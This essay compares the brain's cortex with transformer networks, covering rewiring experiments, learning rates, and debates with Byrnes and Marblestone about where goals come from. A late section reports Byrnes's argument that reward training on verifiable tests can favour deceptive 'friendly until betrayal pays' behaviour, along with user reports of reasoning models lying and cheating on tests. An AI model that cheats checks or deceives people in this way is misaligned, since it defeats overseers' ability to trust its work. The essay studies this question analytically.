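A newborn ferret's A1 had learned nothing from sound, so its closest counterpart is a network that has barely trained when its data change. GPT-2, BERT and the Gemma models had all finished their original training before they received images or speech, so studies of them provide little evidence about newborns. Shinnick's experiment is closer in timing because the network switched to photographs after a very short first stage.

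People born blind also resemble a barely trained network, although their visual cortex did not get a new input through surgery. People who lose their sight as adults are more like a network being fine-tuned, because their visual cortex has learned from decades of vision before touch and hearing gain more influence over it.

Synapses change throughout life, so neither the newborn nor the adult brain resembles a frozen network. Frozen weights are closer to an idealised version of Makin and Krakauer's latent capacities, where an area helps with a new task by using abilities it already had. Lu's random network shows how much fixed circuits can do if the parts around them adapt. The ferrets' ability to detect light might therefore have required little learning in A1 itself. The changes in A1's horizontal connections are better evidence of learning there than the behavioural test is.

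Several effects in the visual cortex are weaker in people who went blind late, but the work on learning rates suggests caution in taking this as evidence that their cortex is not a general learner. The same text-trained network can do badly or well on photographs depending on how large its corrections are. If the cortex makes smaller corrections with age, which Byrnes's model allows, an adult could adapt poorly even with the same algorithm that worked in infancy. Ma's results suggest a reason for such a change, since smaller corrections would protect what the cortex has already learned.

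### Where the matching fails

A standard network starts with random weights, whereas the cortex has its layers and main pathways in place before it learns from the senses. Starting weights set by rule, as in Shinnick's comparison, model this early structure better, but they are still much simpler than the differences between cortical areas.

The cortex is also active before the animal can see. In rewired ferrets, retinal waves presumably reached A1 before the eyes opened, so A1's visual training may have begun with signals the retina produced by itself. The bracket strings are only a loose parallel, because they had nothing to do with images and entered through a table that the researchers discarded. Retinal waves travel along the same fibres as later visual signals and can carry information about which retinal cells are neighbours.

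Engineers also give a network more help than the ferrets had. They add new input and output layers, and in most of these studies they train both with labelled examples. A1 kept its usual incoming fibres from the thalamus and its usual targets, and the ferrets had no labels for what they saw. But the rest of the ferret's brain had normal vision through the other hemisphere and may have helped interpret A1's output.

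The most important difference is that the standard transformer has no counterpart to the auditory cortex. The ferret experiment was informative because the primary auditory cortex (A1) might have been built for sound. When engineers train an untrained transformer on images instead of text, they build an image transformer without rewiring anything. Its success shows that the architecture is general.

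### A fair copy of the ferret experiment

A fair copy of the biological case would need a network with separate pathways for sound and images, each with the settings that best suit its modality. The pathways might differ in how far their connections reach or in how strongly their units feed back to themselves. Each half of the network would have one pathway of each kind, leading to shared later layers. Simple rules would set the starting weights, and artificial waves would provide some early activity. The network would then learn without labels, by predicting its next input.

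Very early in training, the researchers would replace the sound input to the sound pathway in one half of the network with images, sent through the pathway's existing entry. They would also remove that half's normal image input. Later, using only the normal half, they would train the shared layers to give one response to images and another to sounds. They would then send test images only to the rewired pathway. If the network gave the response for images, they would disable that pathway to check that the response depended on it. They would also compare the rewired pathway's connections and the tuning of its units with those of normal sound and image pathways.

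Some versions of this experiment would be impossible in animals. The researchers could make the switch at different points in training, to imitate the loss of a sense at different ages. They could also freeze the rewired pathway to measure how much the performance depends on learning inside it. They would have to choose the learning rate separately for each version, or they might repeat the mistake that Rothermel and colleagues found.

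Researchers could also use a network to test whether the tissue or the unusual mix of retinal cells made the ferrets' orientation maps cruder than normal. One copy of the network's sound pathway could receive clean images, and another could receive images degraded in the way the ferrets' signals probably were. If only the degraded images led to crude maps, the degraded signal would be the more likely explanation in the ferrets too. If clean images also led to crude maps, differences in settings would be enough to produce them.

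Nobody seems to have published an experiment that sends signals from the eye to the prefrontal cortex, but researchers could use the same network to simulate one. They would send images to a pathway with strong feedback, built to hold information rather than to follow its input. If training could weaken the feedback until the pathway processed images well, that would show how areas with different starting settings could still be interchangeable. If training could not change the feedback, the pathway would probably blur successive images together, however general its learning rule was.

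## Whether generality across modalities shows where goals come from

People who cite transformers as evidence for a single cortical algorithm sometimes add that the cortex gets its goals from other, innate parts of the brain. Byrnes holds both views, and they fit together well, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Engineers can train a network on photographs, speech and text without learning anything about where goals come from, because they choose the objective.

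### Changing the data and changing the loss

The formula for a training step shows the difference once we write the data into it:

new w = w − η × ∂L(w; D)/∂w

D is the set of training examples, and L is the loss, an objective that training lowers. (Raising a reward is the same as lowering a loss with the opposite sign.)

Suppose engineers train a network to choose chess moves. They can show it each position as a photograph of the board or as a line of text that lists the pieces. Switching between them changes D, but the network still learns to win as long as L falls when it wins. If the engineers keep the modality the same and reverse the sign of L, the network learns to lose.

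Engineers often change a network's input modality and its training objective together, as Tong and colleagues did by using different losses for text and images. But either can change without the other, and the experiments on new modalities were about the input. When Lu and colleagues gave photographs to a frozen language model, they also supplied the ten categories and the loss that rewarded sorting photographs into them. Omni-C shows how little handling many modalities has to do with having goals. It processes photographs, sound and text, but it only turns each item into a vector, so it has no goals in any ordinary sense.

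### Four kinds of learner

A learner can be general or specialised, and its goals can come from outside or be built in. I count a goal as coming from outside if a separate system computes the objective and training the learner doesn't change that system. In an animal, evolution is the ultimate source of both kinds of goal.

| | Goals from outside the learner | Goals built into the learner |
|---|---|---|
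| General learner | A uniform cortex that the hypothalamus rewards | A robot that acts to keep its own inputs predictable |
| Specialised learner | A cortex with thousands of different algorithms that the hypothalamus rewards | A duckling's circuit for learning and following its mother |

In Byrnes's model, the cortex is uniform and rewards come from outside it. An imaginary robot could instead have no separate source of reward. Each of its parts would adjust its predictions to match its inputs, and would also move the robot so that the inputs match the predictions. The robot would then prefer a predictable world, whether its inputs came from a camera or a microphone.

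In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes imagines a cortex with 50,000 learning algorithms. This specialised learner could still get its goals from outside, because all its rewards could come from the hypothalamus. A specialised learner could also have a built-in goal. An example would be a duckling with a circuit that can learn only what its mother looks like, and that moves the legs towards whatever it has learned. The urge to follow would then be part of how the circuit connects to the legs.

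All four are coherent, and a real brain could combine them. The success of transformers across modalities makes general learners more believable, but it says nothing directly about whether their goals come from outside. It is relevant only to someone who thinks general learners are more likely than specialised ones to have outside goals. If that person puts the chance of outside goals at 80% for both kinds, the total stays at 80% however confident they become that the cortex is general. If they choose 90% for general learners and 60% for specialised ones, and their confidence in a general cortex rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of outside goals rises from 75% to 87%. (These numbers are invented.)

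### Why a general learner needs direction

There is a good reason to choose unequal numbers. The duckling's circuit can have its goal built into its design because the circuit can do only one thing. A learner that could come to bury nuts, seek status or play chess has nothing in its design that favours one of these, so something else must determine which it pursues.

Chen and Macosko illustrate this with AlphaZero. Its reward function checks for checkmate and gives +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The program needs no other measure of success, and its elaborate strategies follow from learning to get the +1. In their terms, the learning subsystem supplies the competence and the steering subsystem supplies the goal. If the two rewards were swapped, the same learner would become very good at losing.

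The best argument for a connection between generality and goals that come from outside the system depends on generality across tasks rather than across modalities. AlphaZero's chess network receives only board positions, yet it could learn to win or to lose. Omni-C handles three modalities but was trained for one narrow purpose. Success with many modalities therefore supports the argument only indirectly, by making it more likely that the cortex can take on many tasks.

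The argument also doesn't show that the direction comes from a different part of the brain. Byrnes allows that different parts of the cortex may have different loss functions. A patch of cortex that learns by predicting its next input could compute its errors locally, and so have its own objective, although predicting well doesn't determine what an animal does with its predictions.

Brain stimulation gives better evidence about where goals are located. Besides the rodent experiments on thirst and nausea, Chen and Macosko cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. One reported effect was déjà vu, which isn't really a drive, so stimulation there evidently affects more than goals. Chen and Macosko also describe caribou that time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature.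 As the climate has warmed, the plants' timing has changed, but the caribou still migrate by day length. This is what we would expect from an innate drive that learning can't easily correct. None of this evidence depends on how general the cortex is.

### How an innate signal could find a learned concept

If the cortex learns from scratch, human goals are harder to specify in advance than AlphaZero's. Checkmate is easy to define, but many human motives involve concepts that a person has to learn. In Asterisk, Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. Shame presumably involves an innate signal, but the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent a scientist, just as it can't specify which will represent the dark shapes that frighten a mouse.

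Byrnes proposes a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. It strengthens its connections to neurons that help with the prediction and weakens the others.

Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal of play. In Byrnes's account, a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers it when there are mild signs of danger, such as being tickled, but no sign of serious trouble. Suppose a baby's cortex has already learned one pattern for wiggling fingers and another for the kitchen. Let c₁ and c₂ be 1 when these patterns are active and 0 when they are not. A simple Thought Assessor could work like this:

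prediction = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

change in each w = η × (laughter signal − prediction) × c

Both weights start at zero, and η is 0.5.

| Event | Prediction | Laughter signal | New w₁ (fingers) | New w₂ (kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickling in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen, no tickling | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tickling in the bedroom | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen, no tickling | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

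After four events, the assessor responds strongly to the fingers and only weakly to the kitchen. The next time an uncle wiggles his fingers from across the room, it predicts laughter before he touches the baby, and the steering subsystem can use that prediction to start the laugh. The genome had to specify the laughter signal, the assessor and the rule for changing its weights. It did not have to specify where in the cortex the pattern for fingers would be. (The rule and numbers are a simplification of mine; Byrnes's circuits are more complicated.)

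As the child's concepts become more abstract, the same process could attach laughter to surprises, jokes and awkward moments. Marblestone adds that the learning subsystem then learns from the laughter which situations count as playful or safe.

Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, mostly in and around the striatum. One would estimate how good a thought is overall, while others would predict reactions such as goosebumps, crying or running away. Researchers have found the proposed laughter circuits in tickled rats, but this is evidence for the innate signal, not for the assessor that learns to predict it. Marblestone sees a possible parallel in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to separate compartments of the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning associations. This is consistent with the brain having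 many training signals, but it doesn't show that they work as Byrnes proposes.

The general idea is older than Byrnes's model. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computational model of how infants might learn to recognise hands. It starts with an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and labels the likely cause as a hand. With an innate face detector added, it can then infer where people are looking, because people tend to look towards hands. Marblestone thinks it would be "something of a fishing expedition" to test Byrnes's version without a better map of the brain.

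Even if Thought Assessors exist, the goal depends on experience as well as the innate signal. If the baby were tickled only in the kitchen, and went there only to be tickled, the signal would not separate the kitchen from the tickling, and the baby might come to find the kitchen funny too. Young songbirds also learn what to aim for, by memorising an older bird's song and then practising until they match it. Some of their dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note came closer to that song or further from it. The urge to copy seems innate, but the song a bird tries to copy depends on which tutor it heard.

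### Marblestone on training signals

Marblestone divides AI research into three ingredients: architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks modern AI has largely mastered the first two, but calls training signals "deeply underexplored". In 2016 he proposed that the brain has many specific objectives that evolved to train different parts of the cortex. Rewarding only survival or reproduction would not work, because by the time the signal arrived the animal would be dead or would have failed to mate. Animals therefore had to evolve rewards for intermediate things, such as food and warmth, and for play and exploration, whose benefits come later.

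If Marblestone is right, the spread of transformers across modalities is evidence about the ingredients that engineers already understand, but reveals little about the one he considers most important in the brain, its objectives. Transformers learned a great deal from very simple objectives, such as predicting the next word, which could suggest that the brain doesn't need an elaborate set either. This is weak evidence against Marblestone's view, because the words came from people who already had human drives. A network that learns to predict those words also picks up some of what those drives led people to say, whereas an infant can't get its first drives this way.

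### Aims that enter with the text

Language models are also the main exception to the neat division between data and goals. A model that learns to predict text lowers the loss

L = −log p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Imagine two collections of letters to a shop, with the shop's replies. In one, nine out of ten replies are polite, and in the other only one in ten is. If p is now the model's probability of a polite reply, its average loss on the first collection is

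−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.9. On the second collection the same loss is lowest when p is 0.1. One model ends up mostly polite and the other mostly rude, although the architecture, the modality and the loss are identical. The difference came entirely from D.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes describes this as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing in the brain works the same way. A language model that sees a word in some context during training becomes more likely to produce that word there. A person who hears a word also learns to predict it, but saying it requires commands to the mouth, which prediction does not supply. Byrnes thinks people imitate only when they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from innate rewards. For example, you may try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, but become less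 likely to try it if someone you despise does.

Byrnes gives the example of seeing Ahmed wait in a queue and then get ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, and would join the queue only if they already wanted some. Most people would also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps with sympathy or scorn. Byrnes attributes this reaction to innate social drives. He guesses that the part of the human reward system that produces compassion and respect for norms is equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of code.

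In Byrnes's view, a language model needs no such code, because human desires and habits "come along for the ride" when it learns to behave like the people who wrote its training text. He therefore expects an AI built like a brain, with aims shaped by reward alone, to be indifferent to people unless someone designs a reward function that makes it care. This argument is theoretical, and it holds only if imitation plays no direct part in how people come to want things.

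In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the companion post, Byrnes defends this assumption with another example. If Alice hears Bob say something baffling, she asks what he means and doesn't start saying it herself. Being able to predict what Bob would say helps her, but a reflex to repeat it would probably get in her way. A commenter answers that people do learn by imitation, and that calling it prediction instead changes little. Byrnes's example is convincing for deliberate speech but less so for accents and mannerisms, which people often pick up without noticing, though Byrnes could say that the motive is unconscious.

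Language models show that a general learner can acquire something like aims without a reward function that specifies them. These aims still come from outside the network, through the training data. This is consistent with the argument that a general learner needs direction from somewhere, but not with the further claim that the direction must come from a separate source of reward.

### What reward training changes

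Most language models are trained first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the ones that receive more reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, it comes from a check on the result, such as running a program's tests.

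Byrnes wrote in 2025 that when a language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that a person would have done it in similar circumstances. He supports this with a partly made-up example in which an untrained network might produce a hard mathematical proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining on text might raise this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1% and verifiable rewards to 30%. If we count each doubling of the probability as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%.

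That is a reasonable way to measure where a skill comes from, but a poor one for an aim. For example, a single bit is enough to specify whether a chess program should win or lose. A chapter title in Byrnes's later interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira calls this later training a "thin layer" of real intelligence, but a layer that is thin in this sense can still determine what a model uses its skills for.

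How much it changes depends on how hard the reward pushes. Developers who use human feedback often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A behaviour that the pretrained model would never produce stays at zero, so this kind of training mostly selects among behaviours that are already there. Byrnes calls it "a gentle thumb on the scale". Without such a limit, he says, training tends to find strange outputs that fool the network supplying the reward.

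He also describes how the mixture of behaviours might change. Some pretrained behaviour is rude or incoherent, some is friendly and stays friendly, and some is treacherous, meaning friendly only until betrayal is advantageous. The table applies the formula to invented starting values and assumed multipliers. Human feedback multiplies the weight of all friendly behaviour by 20, and verifiable rewards then multiply the weight of treacherous behaviour by 4, because cheating sometimes passes the test.

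| Behaviour | After pretraining (%) | After human feedback (%) | After verifiable rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude or incoherent | 50 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Friendly and stays friendly | 45 | 85.7 | 66.7 |
| Friendly until betrayal pays | 5 | 9.5 | 29.6 |

Human feedback removes most of the rude behaviour but leaves the ratio between the two friendly kinds at nine to one, because the people giving feedback can't tell them apart. Verifiable rewards change that ratio. Byrnes drew the same pattern as three pie charts, without measured values. He supports the claim about verifiable rewards partly with theory and partly with reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He notes that some early training environments had faults that let models succeed by cheating, and he expected developers to fix these. He doubts that better environments can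 remove the problem entirely, but says he doesn't know.

User reports are weak evidence about a model's aims, because a model that cheats on a test may have learned a trick for that kind of test rather than a general willingness to deceive. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reward training, in situations where the trick wouldn't help. Byrnes also says his 99% estimate could stop being true if developers do much more training with verifiable rewards, so it is a claim about the models of mid-2025.

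### When the learned aim differs from the reward

A reward can also fail to produce the aim it rewards. In the kind of system Byrnes has in mind, the learner plans using a value function, its learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. Training keeps this estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. For example, a person may refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be intensely rewarding. Because they never try the drug, the innate reward never corrects their estimate.

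Byrnes thinks this matters less for an animal than for a network that stops learning before people use it. An animal keeps learning, so the reward soon corrects most mistaken estimates. The exceptions he names are experiences the learner deliberately avoids, such as the drug, and actions it can't undo.

On this reading of his claim, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply signals that train a person's goals, but they don't contain the goals the person ends up with. Two people with the same innate rewards could want very different things because they had different experiences, avoided different things or learned different concepts. The variety of human ambitions therefore doesn't refute the two-part model, but the model predicts less about any particular ambition than the phrase "goals supplied by innate structures" suggests.

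### What language models lack

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks transformers do roughly the same type of thing as the cortex, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. The commenter, who has worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of subcortical structures that includes the striatum), attributes the main differences between people and language models to the subcortical parts that language models lack. On this view, human-level AI would probably be a language model with some additions.

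Byrnes disagrees. In another thread under the post, he calls the cortex the "secret sauce" and says the other parts of the brain are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to the people who build them. Engineers know about learning from rewards and prediction errors, for example, and use both where they help. He thinks language models lack the cortex's own learning algorithm, which nobody has yet worked out.

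Another commenter cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also notes that several architectures other than the transformer now perform about as well, and takes this to mean that most further gains come from scale. Someone replies that these architectures might instead share a limit of the whole approach. They also argue that the cortex can't be doing what artificial networks do, because even simple conditioned responses depend on the cerebellum. This argument goes too far because, as a different commenter points out, learning to blink at a signal that ends before a puff of air arrives also requires the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex, and learned fear depends on the amygdala.

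If the basal ganglia modeller is right, transformers are good evidence about the cortex, and they lack roughly Byrnes's steering subsystem and the parts that connect it to the cortex. If Byrnes is right, transformers are a poor model of the cortex, and their generality shows only that some general learner is possible. Surprisingly, then, language models would be more useful evidence for Byrnes's account of the brain if the modeller were right about them than if Byrnes were. Language models have improved a great deal since this exchange in 2025, which counts somewhat against Byrnes's low opinion of their algorithm but doesn't show which part of the brain the remaining differences correspond to.

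This is hard to settle with models trained on human text, because the people who wrote it had a hypothalamus and a brainstem as well as a cortex. A language model can therefore sound curious, embarrassed or kind without having any part that produces drives. A network trained only on recordings of weather, rivers and machines would be easier to interpret, because it could become general across several modalities without having anyone's aims to copy. If it then learned to act skilfully as soon as engineers added suitable rewards, that would support the commenter's view. If it predicted the recordings well but learned poorly from any reward they tried, the fault would more likely be in the learning algorithm, as Byrnes believes.
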